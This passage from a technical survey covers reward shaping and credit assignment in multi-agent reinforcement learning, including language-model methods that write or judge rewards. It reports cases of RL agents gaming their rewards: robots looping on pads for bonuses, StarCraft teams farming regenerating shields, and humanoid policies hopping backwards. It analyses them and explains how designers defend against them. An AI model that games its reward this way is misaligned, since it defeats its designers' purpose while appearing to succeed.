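When agents learn separately, each adjusts its policy to the others. A solution then usually means a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can raise its return by changing only its own policy. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) showed that potential-based shaping preserves these equilibria. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved the same result in a different way and added that any other form of shaping may change the equilibria in some game.

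Lu and colleagues give each agent $i$ its own potential $\Phi_i$ and its own shaping reward $\gamma\Phi_i(s') - \Phi_i(s)$. At an equilibrium, the value of agent $i$'s policy in a state $s$ is at least as high as that of any alternative policy. Subtracting $\Phi_i(s)$ from both sides preserves this inequality and gives the values in the game with shaping. A designer can also shape the rewards of only some agents, and *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the equilibria stay the same however many agents receive the shaping reward.

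When a team shares a task reward, each agent's shaped return is the team's return minus a constant specific to that agent, so agents with different potentials still agree about which joint behaviour is best. Personal bonuses can destroy that agreement. If a robot in the two-pad room personally receives 1 whenever it steps onto a pad, it can step on and off forever without a partner and earn $1/(1 - 0.81)$, or about 5.3, while opening the door at once earns it 2.

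The potential must depend on the state and not on what the other agents do, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out. The paper's counterexample is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If each player instead receives the sum of both rewards, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. A designer may well want that result, but summing the rewards changes the game, which potential-based shaping would not do.

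#### Which equilibrium the team reaches

Shaping that preserves the equilibria also preserves the bad ones. Two robots that both stay in their corners are in equilibrium, because neither can open the door if the other never goes near a pad. They are still in equilibrium after shaping, because a robot that leaves its corner and waits on a pad earns 0.9 when it arrives and then loses 0.1 at every step, for a discounted total of zero.

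A task can also have both a fast solution and a slow one. Suppose the robots start beside different pads, and swapping sides would take them five extra steps. The team earns 1 if each robot goes to the nearer pad, and $0.9^5$, or about 0.59, if each goes to the far pad and waits there. Both arrangements are equilibria, because a robot that switches alone ends up at the same pad as its partner. A designer who confuses the two pad entries might give each robot a potential of 1 for being on the far pad. Both arrangements would remain equilibria, but early in training each robot would be rewarded for going the wrong way.

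The result is therefore less useful for a team than for a single agent that learns until it finds the best policy. Ritz and colleagues note that potential-based shaping can improve or worsen a team's performance, depending on the task and on how good the designer's heuristic is. *ARMS* (2026), which introduces automatic reward shaping for teams with sparse rewards, presents evidence that more exploration makes teams less likely to settle too early on poor behaviour. In larger tasks, agents may not reach an equilibrium. Wong and colleagues observe that methods built on equilibria either assume unlimited computing power or have been confined to small grid worlds.

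### Difference rewards

Potentials address the delay before a reward arrives. The other half of credit assignment is working out who earned it, which is the purpose of difference rewards. Wolpert and Tumer introduced the idea, and Tumer and Agogino developed it further. Let $G(z)$ be the team's score when the agents do $z$, and let $z_{-i}$ be the same behaviour with agent $i$ removed or replaced by a default action. Agent $i$ then receives

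$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i}).$$

The subtracted term does not depend on what agent $i$ does. Anything the agent changes about its own behaviour therefore alters $D_i$ and the team's score by the same amount, and it cannot gain at the team's expense. In the two-pad room, the calculation is short:

| Situation | Team's score | Score without this robot | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is on one pad and a teammate is on the other | 1 | 0 | 1 |
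| The robot is idle while two teammates stand on the pads | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot is on a pad and nobody is on the other | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The robot shares a pad with one teammate and a third is on the other pad | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The idle robot no longer receives a reward for its teammates' work, which solves the problem of the third robot from the previous section. But when two robots share a pad, the method gives both of them 0 because either could leave without shutting the door, even though one of them has to stay.

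A robot alone on a pad also receives 0, which is the method's main limitation. With two robots, the difference reward is zero whenever the team's reward is zero, so the chance of getting a useful signal from random placement is still two in 625. Difference rewards show which robots contributed to a success, but they don't make the first success more likely.

They also require the designer to know a lot about the state. The entry for pad A is on when any robot stands there, so it doesn't show whether the pad would still be on without the first robot. To work that out, the designer has to know which coordinates belong to that robot and where the pad is, then recalculate the entry. This is harder in a StarCraft battle, where removing one unit changes what happens afterwards, so the designer needs a second simulation or an estimate.

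Devlin and colleagues combined the two methods in 2014. One version adds potential-based shaping to the difference reward:

$$r_i = D_i + \gamma\,\Phi_i(s') - \Phi_i(s).$$

If $\Phi_i$ is 1 when robot $i$ is on a pad and 0 otherwise, a robot that steps onto a pad alone now earns 0.9 instead of nothing, and an idle robot still earns nothing. The potential has to depend only on the robot's own position, because if it counted all the occupied pads, the idle robot would again be rewarded for other robots' steps.

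Their other version keeps the team reward and uses $G(z_{-i})$, the score without agent $i$, as that agent's potential, so the designer doesn't have to write one. But it wouldn't help two robots in the two-pad room, because a single robot can never open the door and the potential would always be zero.

### How people write rewards in practice

Designers usually arrive at a reward by trial and error rather than starting from a theorem. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward this way. Knox and colleagues, in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), found the same practice in research on self-driving cars. Eight of the research teams they contacted described their process, and all eight had started with a weighted sum and adjusted the weights or the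 terms until the car drove acceptably.

Booth and colleagues then tested what this process produces. Their task, Hungry Thirsty, is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its true score is the number of time steps, out of 200, that it spends not hungry. A reward function for this task is only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

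The researchers compared 5,196 such reward functions under different discount factors, learning rates and algorithms. The rankings were largely uncorrelated across settings, so a reward that worked well in one could fail in another. The researchers call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely.

Next they asked 30 expert practitioners to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward, and to train the best agent they could. 68% overfitted the reward to their choice of algorithm or settings. More worryingly, 53% wrote at least one reward whose optimal policy did not perform the task they had in mind. The experts tended to judge how good each state or action was by itself, whereas the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over time. The pad bonus is a mistake of this kind. Each step onto a pad is good, so a designer who scores steps one at a time has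 no reason not to give it a 1.

The task had one agent and four numbers to choose, so writing a reward for a team is probably harder. But the experts had far less time than they would have on a real project, and more testing would have exposed some of the mistakes.

Papers often leave out details that readers need to check a reward. Knox and colleagues closely examined ten driving papers, and only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, conditions for ending an episode and time step length. They had to ask for the missing details. If a paper on the two-pad room left out the discount factor, readers could not tell whether the room's bonus was safe.

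Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks for rewards, including whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also concerns driving, found no other comprehensive method for validating rewards, but considered the check for unwanted behaviour impractical to do by hand in a setting as complex as driving.

Another approach, presented in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), is to look for situations in which a reward fails and show them to the designer. He and Dragan tried this with 14 robotics experts, who revised rewards for simplified driving tasks over four rounds. The researchers had no true reward to compare the results with, so they counted violations of seven rules, such as not colliding and not leaving the track. Being able to read a hand-written reward is therefore less useful than it appears,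 because an expert can read every term and still not foresee what an agent will do to maximise the total.

### When hand-written rewards mislead

The StarCraft teams that kept damaging regenerating shields were exploiting another form of the two-pad loop. Basing the shaping reward on a potential would remove the loop. If the potential were minus the enemies' total health and shields, the team would lose the reward it had gained from damaging a shield when that shield recovered.

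Rewards in newer benchmarks have similar weaknesses. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined the rewards supplied with HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. Of 67 trained policies for walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75% of the supplied reward, and two human raters judged all nine unnatural. To rule out an accident of training, the researchers also wrote two policies by hand. One hopped facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both scored about as well as the trained ones. Both raters helped write the paper, but few people would accept hopping backwards as walking. In a different benchmark, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Each robot learned alone, so coordination did not cause these failures.

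In the factory experiments of Ritz and colleagues, a reward hampered a cooperative team. Most of its penalties did not conflict with the goal. A machine of the wrong type left an item unchanged, and an agent that tried to enter a full square stayed where it was, so agents gained nothing by breaking these rules. In principle, a team that worked fast would obey them even without the penalties.

With four agents, the full set of penalties reduced violations without slowing the team down. With eight agents, it again reduced violations, but the team took longer to finish under all three learning algorithms. Even with four agents, the penalty for operating a machine slowed the team when the researchers tested it separately, and the higher they set it, the longer the team took. This is probably because agents have to try machines to discover which ones they need, and the penalty discourages them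 from trying.

The emergency signal created a conflict because agents had to freeze while it was on but could finish sooner by ignoring it. Six agents trained with all the penalties from the start learned to obey the signal, but they did not finish their work within the 50 steps allowed. When the intermediate rewards were removed, leaving a reward of 5 for a completed item and a small penalty for each step, even four agents failed to learn.

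Ritz and colleagues drew on the form of potential-based shaping and rewarded their agents for changes in a potential. The proof that such shaping preserves the optimal policy for the original task reward could not apply, because they had no separate task reward and the potential itself was the objective.

They had more success when they first trained the agents to complete tasks with only the step cost and the penalty for leaving the paths, then added the other penalties later. Six agents trained this way obeyed the emergency signal and still finished their work. With eight agents, the simplest of the three algorithms ended up nearly as fast as it had been without most of the penalties, and it committed almost as few violations as it had with all of them in place from the start. But the late changes disrupted another algorithm, value decomposition, which ended up only slightly faster than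 it had been with every penalty from the start. The researchers concluded that a penalty's size and timing both matter, which means the designer also has to find the right timing by trial and error.

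## Supplying descriptions: manuals, captions and language-model judgments

A designer writing a potential that sends one robot to each pad has to know which entries belong to the pads and decide which robot goes where. Another approach is to put the missing information into words and have a language model do some of this work.

People already state their goals in language, so someone who wants the door open can say so without knowing anything about rewards or discount factors. Du and colleagues add that a goal in words can be more abstract than a goal given as a state. "Open the door" covers every arrangement of the room in which the door is open, so nobody has to list them.

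Language models also supply common sense about the order of steps. Li and colleagues observe that people who see Overcooked know at once that the ingredients have to be ready before anyone can cook. A learning algorithm has to discover this from rare rewards.

A language model can also use common sense to divide tasks among a team. In the two-pad room, it can fill the gap in the manual by sending the first robot to A and the second to B.

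### Rewarding an agent for sensible goals

Many methods for dealing with sparse rewards give an agent a bonus for reaching states it has not seen before. But static on a television is always new, so an agent can spend its whole training watching it. Du and colleagues designed ELLM (Exploring with Large Language Models) to reward only novelty that a person would consider useful. ELLM trains a single agent, but much of the work on teams builds on it.

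At each step, a captioner turns the agent's observation into a sentence listing what the agent sees and carries. A language model receives this sentence with a list of possible verbs and suggests goals, such as "drink water" or "attack cow". A second captioner describes what the agent has just done. If that description is close enough in meaning to a suggested goal, the agent earns a reward.

To measure closeness, a separate network $E$ converts each sentence into a vector, so that sentences with similar meanings point in similar directions. If $c$ is the caption of the agent's last step and $g_1, \dots, g_k$ are the suggested goals, the best match is

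$$\Delta = \max_{i} \frac{E(c) \cdot E(g_i)}{\lVert E(c) \rVert\, \lVert E(g_i) \rVert}.$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The agent receives $\Delta$ if the similarity exceeds a fixed threshold and 0 otherwise. It can earn the reward for each goal only once per episode. This rule proved essential because it stops the agent from repeating an easy goal.

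Du and colleagues tested the method in the survival game Crafter. They made exploration harder by expanding the 17 actions to 260 verb-noun combinations, many nonsensical, such as "drink furnace". The agent never saw the game's list of achievements, but it learned to unlock about six per episode. An agent with a perfect list of sensible goals unlocked about nine, and methods that rewarded novelty alone unlocked fewer than three. These are averages over five random seeds.

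Only about 65% of the language model's suggestions were sensible and achievable, and nearly a third of the goals that earned a reward went against common sense. Six of the ten sensible actions that earned rewards came from example suggestions that the researchers had put in the prompt. However, the agent explored about as well in a preliminary test with only two example goals in the prompt.

#### What the captioner needs

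ELLM's captions depend on names that people had already put into the game. The simulator stores a word for each square of the map, and a template turns the words for visible squares into a sentence. The second captioner is simpler and uses the name of each action in the expanded set, such as "eat cow", as its caption.

In the two-pad room, the same template could produce only something like "Entry 7 is on". A language model has no reason to prefer entry 7 to entry 12, so it could not suggest a useful goal, and no similarity score would fix that.

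If the simulator has no names, a designer can train a captioner on examples. Du and colleagues trained one on 847 captions written by people and 900 synthetic ones. Performance fell but stayed fairly good across three seeds. They concede that in some environments, training a captioner might take more effort than recording demonstrations or writing the reward by hand. It would in the two-pad room, because anyone who could caption the 24 numbers correctly would already know which entries to reward.

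### Giving each agent a subgoal

Li and colleagues' method, SAMA (Semantically Aligned task decomposition in MARL), extends the idea to teams. The language model supplies most of the text as well as the goals. The method has four stages:

1. **Preparing the text.** The language model writes the manual from published papers (four of them for Overcooked) and uses the source code to caption each state, for example "one onion is on the shared bar".
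2. **Planning.** The model picks out the objects that matter, chooses the team's next goal, splits it into one subgoal per agent and assigns the subgoals.
3. **Training.** Each agent's network receives the manual and its subgoal as text, along with its ordinary observation. The language model writes a short program for each subgoal that returns 1 if the agent has achieved it and 0 if not, and the agents train on these rewards.
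4. **Replanning.** If an agent fails, the model decides whether the fault lay in the subgoals or in their assignment, and tries again.

One of the prompts includes a worked example from Forced Coordination, the Overcooked layout in which a counter separates a cook who has the onions from a cook who has the pots. A poor plan tells the first cook to put an onion on the counter and the second to carry an onion from the counter to a pot, which fails because the counter is still empty. A better plan tells the second cook to go to the counter and wait. Rewards for individual progress would not naturally lead a cook to wait, but waiting is an obvious move to anyone who understands the wording of the plan.

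Asking a language model for a plan at every training step would be slow and expensive, so Li and colleagues had the model generate varied states and subgoals beforehand and trained the agents on those. During play, the model only has to choose subgoals that the agents have already learned to follow.

#### How accurate the generated text was

The Overcooked manual is mostly right. It calls the pots "crafting tables" and gives the cooking time as 20 seconds instead of 20 time steps, but neither error changes the order of the tasks.

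Mistakes in the checking programs matter more, because agents train on their output. The printed check for placing an onion in a pot returns 1 if the ingredient is valid and the pot has room, so it tests whether a cook could add an onion. Unless the surrounding code runs the check only when a cook places something, it would reward a cook for doing nothing near an empty pot.

Li and colleagues found that the generated checks led to slightly worse results than their own hand-written ones in Overcooked and similar results in MiniRTS, a strategy game. They explain that a check in MiniRTS mostly has to count units or buildings of a certain type. In Overcooked, a program confirming that a cook has moved an onion to a pot has to compare the number of onions there now with the number before. This comparison was possible only because the state already had names that people could understand.

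#### Overcooked and MiniRTS results

On the five original Overcooked layouts, SAMA came close to the best existing methods and sometimes beat them, using a tenth to a fifth as many training samples. Li and colleagues averaged the results over 10 seeds. Three methods that discover subgoals or roles without language did poorly.

The saving is less clear-cut for two reasons. Most of the strongest competitors were built to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, a skill this comparison did not measure. The reported performance also leaves out the experience from replanning. Each retry resets the game and replays the earlier subgoals to return to the point of failure, which is possible in a simulator but not in a real kitchen.

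In MiniRTS, a team gathers resources, constructs buildings and trains an army. Unit types beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors, so the right army depends on the enemy's. The reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step. Li and colleagues split control of the units between two agents and measured win rates over 100 games with each of three seeds. SAMA's win rate came close to that of RED, an earlier method whose agents follow commands from a script that has perfect information.

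This result provides little evidence about learning from a sparse reward, because both methods started from RED's pretrained policy and trained in the same way. They differed only in testing, when a language model gave SAMA's agents their commands. The researchers also based the model's prompts on the enemy's true units, although the game hides units that the agents have not discovered. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can choose the right counter to a known army, but not that it could have worked out what the enemy was building.

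A smaller experiment is closer to the two-pad room. Two agents had to cross a frozen lake and each reach a target without falling into a hole. They observed only their own and each other's coordinates, so the language model had no information about where the holes were. SAMA and two other language-model planners all failed. Li and colleagues conclude that common sense cannot produce a good plan in advance for this task, since the agents have to find the holes by exploring. The researchers had chosen Overcooked partly because existing scripts could easily turn its states, actions and rewards into text.

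### Asking which state is better

A language model that cannot plan a whole task may still be able to tell which of two states shows more progress. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) used such comparisons in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* to build a separate shaping reward for each agent.

Lin and colleagues describe the same pair of states once for each agent, labelling that agent "ego" and the others "teammate". If the first robot steps towards pad A while the second walks away from pad B, the language model can answer that the new state is better from the first robot's point of view and worse from the second's. A single judgment of the whole team would not distinguish the good move from the bad one.

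The prompt also tells the model to assume that the teammate will do what is best for the team. Without this assumption, when neither robot has committed to a pad, each one's best move depends on a guess about the other, and the rankings could encourage both to keep switching pads. The assumption also stops the rankings from rewarding one agent for doing a lazy partner's work.

#### From rankings to rewards

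A network learns a score $\sigma_i$ for what agent $i$ observes. The method treats the probability that the model prefers observation $a$ to observation $b$ as

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\sigma_i(a) - \sigma_i(b))}},$$

and training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the rankings. If the agent's observation then changes from $o^i$ to $o'^i$, its shaping reward is

$$r_i = \sigma_i(o'^i) - \sigma_i(o^i).$$

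This arrangement makes inconsistent answers less harmful because the size of the reward reflects how consistent the answers are. If the model picks each of two states half the time, their best-fitting scores are equal and moving between them gives no reward. If it picks one of them in three answers out of four, the best-fitting difference between their scores, for that pair alone, is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

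Asking four times about each pair helps a great deal if the mistakes are independent:

| Chance that one answer is right | Most of the four are right | Two against two | Most of the four are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | 26% | 8% |
| 80% | 82% | 15% | 3% |

At 70% accuracy, the share of pairs that push the agent in the wrong direction drops from 30% to about 8%, and most of the other mistakes become ties.

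The reward is similar to potential-based shaping, except that an agent that stays still always receives 0, even if a teammate's movement has changed its score. Suppose the first robot scores 1 when it is on the pad farther from its teammate and 0 everywhere else. When the teammate crosses the room, the first robot's score drops to 0, but it receives no penalty because it stood still. It can then walk to the other pad and gain 1, and it can repeat this as long as the teammate keeps crossing the room. The teams that Lin and colleagues trained to the best possible return clearly avoided such loops, but the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged does not apply.

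#### Results with good and bad rankings

Lin and colleagues ran three tests, each with three random seeds. In Two-Switch, two agents must trigger two switches to unlock a door. In Victim-Rubble, one agent heals victims and the other clears the rubble that blocks the way to some of them. In Pistonball, five pistons move up and down to roll a ball to the left. They collected 4,400 ranked pairs of states for Two-Switch, 2,000 for each agent in Victim-Rubble and 1,000 for Pistonball.

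With rankings from GPT-4o, the Two-Switch team reached the best possible return within 250,000 steps, faster than teams trained on hand-written team or individual rewards. A team trained with value decomposition also learned the task, but took a few hundred thousand more steps. Rankings from a small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, were too noisy to train a useful Two-Switch team, although they worked well in the other two tasks. With rankings from a compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter model, the team learned slowly when the model gave one answer per pair, but did better than teams trained on the hand-written rewards when it gave two.

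The researchers also made artificial rankings by randomly reversing some of the correct ones. In Two-Switch, four sets of rankings that were each 80% correct produced the best possible return. A single set that was 70% correct failed, while four such sets produced some useful policies.

Averaging works best on random reversals. GPT-4o had some trouble with the physics of Pistonball and trained its team more slowly than either Llama model. A model that misunderstands how the ball rolls will probably give the same wrong answer all four times, which makes the answer look certain.

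People make consistent mistakes too. For comparison with GPT-4o, Lin and colleagues wrote a rule that ranked states according to their own judgment. In Victim-Rubble, the rule always put clearing blocking rubble first, even when harmless rubble was close by and going back for it later would take longer. The team of agents trained on this rule learned slightly more slowly than the one trained on GPT-4o's rankings.

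The text given to the language model contained some of the answer. In Victim-Rubble, the prompt described pieces of rubble as "blocking the only passage" and stated that the other agent would wait for a clear path. If the caption had given only coordinates, the model would have had to work this out from the map.

For tasks without a written goal, the researchers propose letting the agents act at random until they complete the task, then describing the states in which the team's reward was not zero. This would work in the two-pad room, where success by chance is not very rare, but not in a task that random agents never finish. Even in the two-pad room, someone would still have to translate the 24 numbers that represent a successful state into words.

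#### Comments from people

People can also comment while a team is learning. *M3HF* (2025) pauses training from time to time so that people, expert or not, can watch the agents and say what should change. A language model identifies which agents each comment concerns and uses templates to turn it into new reward terms. The weights on these terms shrink over time and depend on how the team performs, which limits the damage from bad advice.

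A comment such as "You both keep going to the same pad" identifies the team's problem directly, and a person can make it without knowing what the 24 numbers mean. But the program that turns the comment into a reward needs those meanings to find the robots' positions and the pads in the state, so comments can replace a manual more easily than they can replace variable names.

### Recognising key states with code

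ELLM needs a caption at every step, and Lin and colleagues' method needs thousands of rankings. LEMAE, the method in *Stop Wandering, Find the Keys*, typically needs no more than three language-model calls per task, all before training starts.

The model receives a description of the task and an explanation of each part of the state. It lists the intermediate states the team should try to reach, called key states, and writes a true-or-false function for each. For the two-pad room, one function might check whether `pad_a_pressed` is on. The model then reviews its answer. The program runs every function on real states and sends any errors back to the model until all the functions work.

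These functions label the states in each recorded episode. If the team reached a key state $\kappa$, the method goes back over the steps that led there and rewards each one for bringing the team closer:

$$r_t = d(s_t, \kappa) - d(s_{t+1}, \kappa).$$

The distance $d$ counts only the entries that the function for $\kappa$ reads, so irrelevant parts of the state don't affect it. Every agent receives the same reward. The reward resembles a potential, but the target changes during an episode, so the usual guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't automatically apply.

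The method also records the order in which teams reach key states and explores more randomly where it has few known next steps. Once it finds a successful route, it discards the branches that did not lead to success.

#### Why recognition is easier than description

In the Pass task, two agents start on one side of a wall and have to reach the other. A door in the wall stays open only while an agent stands on one of two invisible switches. One agent has to hold the door open for the other, who must then find the second switch and stand on it so that the first can follow.

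The language model can write a function that detects an open door, but it cannot specify which square the first agent should go to, because it has not been given the switches' locations. When the agents find a switch by accident and the door opens, the function marks that state, and the method uses it as a target from then on.

Over five seeds, teams trained with LEMAE needed about 153,000 steps of exploration to find their first success in Pass. CMAE, a strong exploration method that does not use language, needed about 2.1 million. In three similar tasks, LEMAE was between 4.6 and at least 6.7 times faster. It also did well in StarCraft battles that rewarded only victory, sometimes matching or beating an algorithm trained on the benchmark's usual dense reward.

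In the same tests, the researchers adapted ELLM to teams and replaced its cosine similarity with generated functions, which they found more effective. The adapted version still performed worse than LEMAE, especially in harder battles.

The researchers invented a new task called River to rule out the possibility that the language model had memorised well-known tasks. In River, Alice is afraid of water and can cross only if Bob stands in the river as a bridge. LEMAE beat the other methods here too. The agents observed only four coordinates, about as little as in the frozen-lake task where SAMA failed. The difference is probably that a description can explain how Alice crosses a river, whereas no general description of a frozen lake gives the positions of its holes.

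#### Using pictures

A picture can supply some of the meaning that a list of numbers lacks. In a version of Pass with images, a language model defined the key states in words and GPT-4o judged whether each picture matched a definition, correctly for 98% of 50 sampled pictures. The team trained this way did about as well as one trained with a hand-designed dense reward. But the method still had to locate objects in the picture to calculate distances, and the pictures in Pass are simple maps of two agents and a door, which are much easier to read than a camera image of a busy warehouse.

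*Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses pictures of simulated football matches. A vision-language model scores how well the current picture matches a written instruction, and this score serves as the potential. A larger model is given replays and selects which of several prepared potentials to use next. People therefore no longer have to explain the state variables, but they still have to write the instructions.

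An image helps only if the important feature is visible. If the two pads look like the rest of the floor, a picture of the room is no more informative than the list of numbers.

### Where the words came from

In the experiments on ELLM, SAMA, per-agent rankings and LEMAE, people had already given meaning to the state before the language model became involved:

| Work | What people supplied | What the language model produced | How anyone checked it |
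|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Names of objects and actions, caption templates, example goals | Suggested goals | The researchers sorted the suggestions into sensible and faulty ones |
| Li and colleagues | Published papers, source code, worked examples | Manual, captions, subgoals and 0/1 checks | Replanning after failure, and a comparison with hand-written checks |
| Lin and colleagues | Prompts explaining the task, roles and surroundings | Rankings of pairs of states | Repeated questions, and a comparison with a hand-written rule |
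| *Stop Wandering, Find the Keys* | Official documentation of the task and the state | Key states and functions to recognise them | A review by the model, and test runs of the code |

LEMAE's StarCraft prompt documents in detail what each number in the state means, including each unit's health, weapon cooldown and position. It also includes an instruction to ignore the part of the state that records the agents' last actions.

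Most of these checks catch only certain mistakes. A function can run without errors and still test for the wrong thing, and a model that reviews its own answer may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error.

### When a description leaves something out

In the two-pad room, the caption "Both robots are standing on a pad" is true when the robots are on different pads, but also when both are on pad A and the door is shut. A method that rewards the match between this caption and the goal "Stand on the pads" would reward the team in both cases. The caption is accurate but omits which pad each robot is on, and no improvement to the language model would recover that detail from it.

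ELLM's captions had a similar gap. They listed the kinds of object in view but not how many there were or how they were arranged. One later task was to plant two plants in a row. Du and colleagues note that even a highly skilled agent could not have learned this beforehand, because the captioner could not describe a row.

Their trained captioner also made wording errors. It missed 11% of achievements on average but missed "chop grass" every time. The people who wrote the training captions had described the result, collecting a sapling, and the similarity score did not match the two phrases. It also confused achievements whose descriptions shared words such as "wood" or "stone", which could reward the agent for things it had not done.

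The language model can also leave out a goal. Its suggestions never included making a wooden pickaxe, which a player needs to mine stone. Du and colleagues warn that such an omission can permanently prevent an agent from learning a key skill. They suggest adding a novelty reward, so that the agent still has some incentive to try things outside the model's suggestions.

*Stop Wandering, Find the Keys* measured the effect of missing and false key states in three StarCraft battles. The researchers removed half of the key states at random or added false ones, which encouraged the team to bring a randomly chosen entry in the state to zero. The table gives the win rates:

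| Battle | Original key states | Half removed | Largest number of false ones added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z (nine units against nine) | 98% | 97% | 89% |
| 3s_vs_5z (three against five) | 83% | 57% | 66% |
| MMM2 (ten against twelve) | 89% | 79% | 79% |

The removals hurt the team of three most. In this battle, ranged units have to stay out of reach for a hundred steps or more, so it may depend more on intermediate guidance than the others do. Its results after the removals also varied widely between seeds.

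Removing key states at random is probably a milder test than a real gap in the documentation. When half the key states are removed at random, some runs still keep the important one. But if the documentation never mentions a feature, the language model has no basis for writing a function for it, so the same key state will be missing from every run.

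## Having a language model write the reward from code

Documentation can leave out a feature, but a simulator's source code has to cover everything that affects the task, or the simulator would not work. The code for the two-pad room would contain something like this:

```
door_open = pad_a_pressed and pad_b_pressed
if door_open:
    reward = 1
    episode_over = True
```

These lines name the three entries that matter and show how they are related and what the goal is. Code carries meaning in its logic as well as its names, so some of this information would remain even if the programmer had called the pads `x7` and `x12`. The code would still show that both pads have to be on before the reward arrives.

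On this view, a language model can work from the code, or from a list of the simulator's named signals, without a separate written description. It writes a *reward program*, which is executable code that computes the reward from the state and the agents' actions. Records of earlier training can add what the code doesn't show, for example that both robots keep going to pad A.

Reward programs also run faster and cost less than calls to a language model. Su and colleagues estimate that a call to GPT-4 takes 1 to 10 seconds and costs 1 to 10 cents, whereas a simple reward function takes microseconds. The language model is needed only while the reward is being designed, because training uses the finished program.

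### The first reward programs

Two papers on single robots established the approach. *Text2Reward* (2023) generates rewards from a goal in plain language and a compact representation of the environment. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, these rewards trained robots at least as well as rewards written by experts, and people's comments could improve the results further. *Eureka* (2023) replaced the comments with an automatic search. It takes a task description, the environment's code and a fitness function that scores trained policies. The language model writes a batch of rewards, each reward is used to train a policy, and the model then revises the reward whose policy scored highest. According to Su and colleagues, Eureka's rewards beat expert rewards on 83% of 29 simulated robotics tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

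These methods use search because the first reward a model writes may not run, or may run but teach the task badly. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such methods often need human feedback or extensive search because they write one complicated reward for the whole task. It divides the task into short subtasks instead.

A language model can fail to write a working reward even when it has access to the code. *Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied *Eureka*'s method to a robot hand that had to turn an object without dropping it. The environment had more than 70 variables, compared with about ten in the original examples. With *Eureka*'s prompt, none of the five language models tested produced a reward that solved the task.

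The researchers changed the prompt to list every variable with its type, and they let the language model set the size of the bonus for success and the penalty for ending an episode early. With both changes, the solve rate ranged from 10% to 84%, depending on the model. All five models needed control over the bonus and penalty, and three also needed the list of variables. The names of the seventy variables did not specify what the hand was supposed to do, so the prompt also needed a task description. The researchers had to experiment with its wording, because simpler versions were unclear and very detailed ones introduced their own biases.

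The best generated rewards used between 5 and 12 variables, while the hand-written one used 66. In simulation, the generated rewards produced more rotations per episode (5.3 to 5.5, compared with 4.9 for the hand-written one), but episodes ended a few seconds sooner.

### A search judged by soups delivered

Urgun and Gungor applied this kind of search to cooperating agents in March 2026. Their language model receives a description of the Overcooked task, a list of the signals the simulator exposes, the required format for a reward program and a summary of earlier attempts. It writes four programs at a time. Each program takes the task reward and features of the latest step, and returns a separate shaping reward for each cook.

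An automatic filter checks the programs before training begins. A program has to accept the right inputs and return the right outputs, give the same answer for the same inputs, keep its rewards within fixed limits, and run even if the simulator omits a signal. If a program crashes, the language model receives the error message and has a limited number of attempts to fix the code. The filter catches broken code, but it would accept a program that rewards both robots for going to pad A.

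The search then uses each program that passes to train a new team from scratch, in a short run of 21 iterations of MAPPO. It ranks the programs by task reward alone, ignoring shaping rewards. This is the main protection against reward hacking, which is earning a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. For example, under the pad bonus described earlier, two robots that take turns forever earn 10 points of shaping reward but open no doors, so a search that counted opened doors would rank that bonus last.

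Selecting among the generated reward programs does not restore the guarantee that potential-based shaping provides, because the programs can take any form. It shows only that one team of agents did well at the real task after a certain amount of training.

#### What the language model learns between rounds

A low score does not explain what went wrong, so Urgun and Gungor also measure how each program affected the cooks. The first measure is payoff imbalance. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the discounted totals of shaping reward that the two cooks received, it is

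$$\Delta = \frac{|S_1 - S_2|}{|S_1| + |S_2|},$$

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Equal totals give 0, and a program that rewards only one cook gives 1.

The second measure, incentive alignment, is the correlation between the two cooks' shaping rewards from step to step. The third, action coupling, is how much one cook's action reveals about the other's:

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{I(A_1; A_2)}{\sqrt{H(A_1)\,H(A_2)}}.$$

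Here $H$ is the entropy of a cook's actions, or how unpredictable they are, and $I$ is the information that the two cooks' actions share. The result is 0 if the cooks act independently and 1 if each cook's action fully determines the other's.

These measurements don't always reflect how well the agents cooperate. Suppose one cook earns a reward for putting an onion on the counter and the other earns the same reward for picking it up a moment later. If this happens once in ten steps, the correlation between their rewards is −1/9, although the handover was perfect. Two cooks who block each other in a corridor and keep sidestepping in unison would score 1 for action coupling. Urgun and Gungor give these measurements to the language model as feedback but don't use them for selection, which seems wise.

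The reported results fit this reading. Alignment rose in three of the four kitchens. In Forced Coordination, where the cooks depend on handovers, the notable change was a fall in payoff imbalance, so both cooks were receiving guidance.

#### Results in four kitchens

The search ran for two rounds, with four programs in each. The table shows the average task reward per episode of 200 steps, where each soup is worth 20 points:

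| Kitchen | Task reward alone | Best program, round one | Best program, round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
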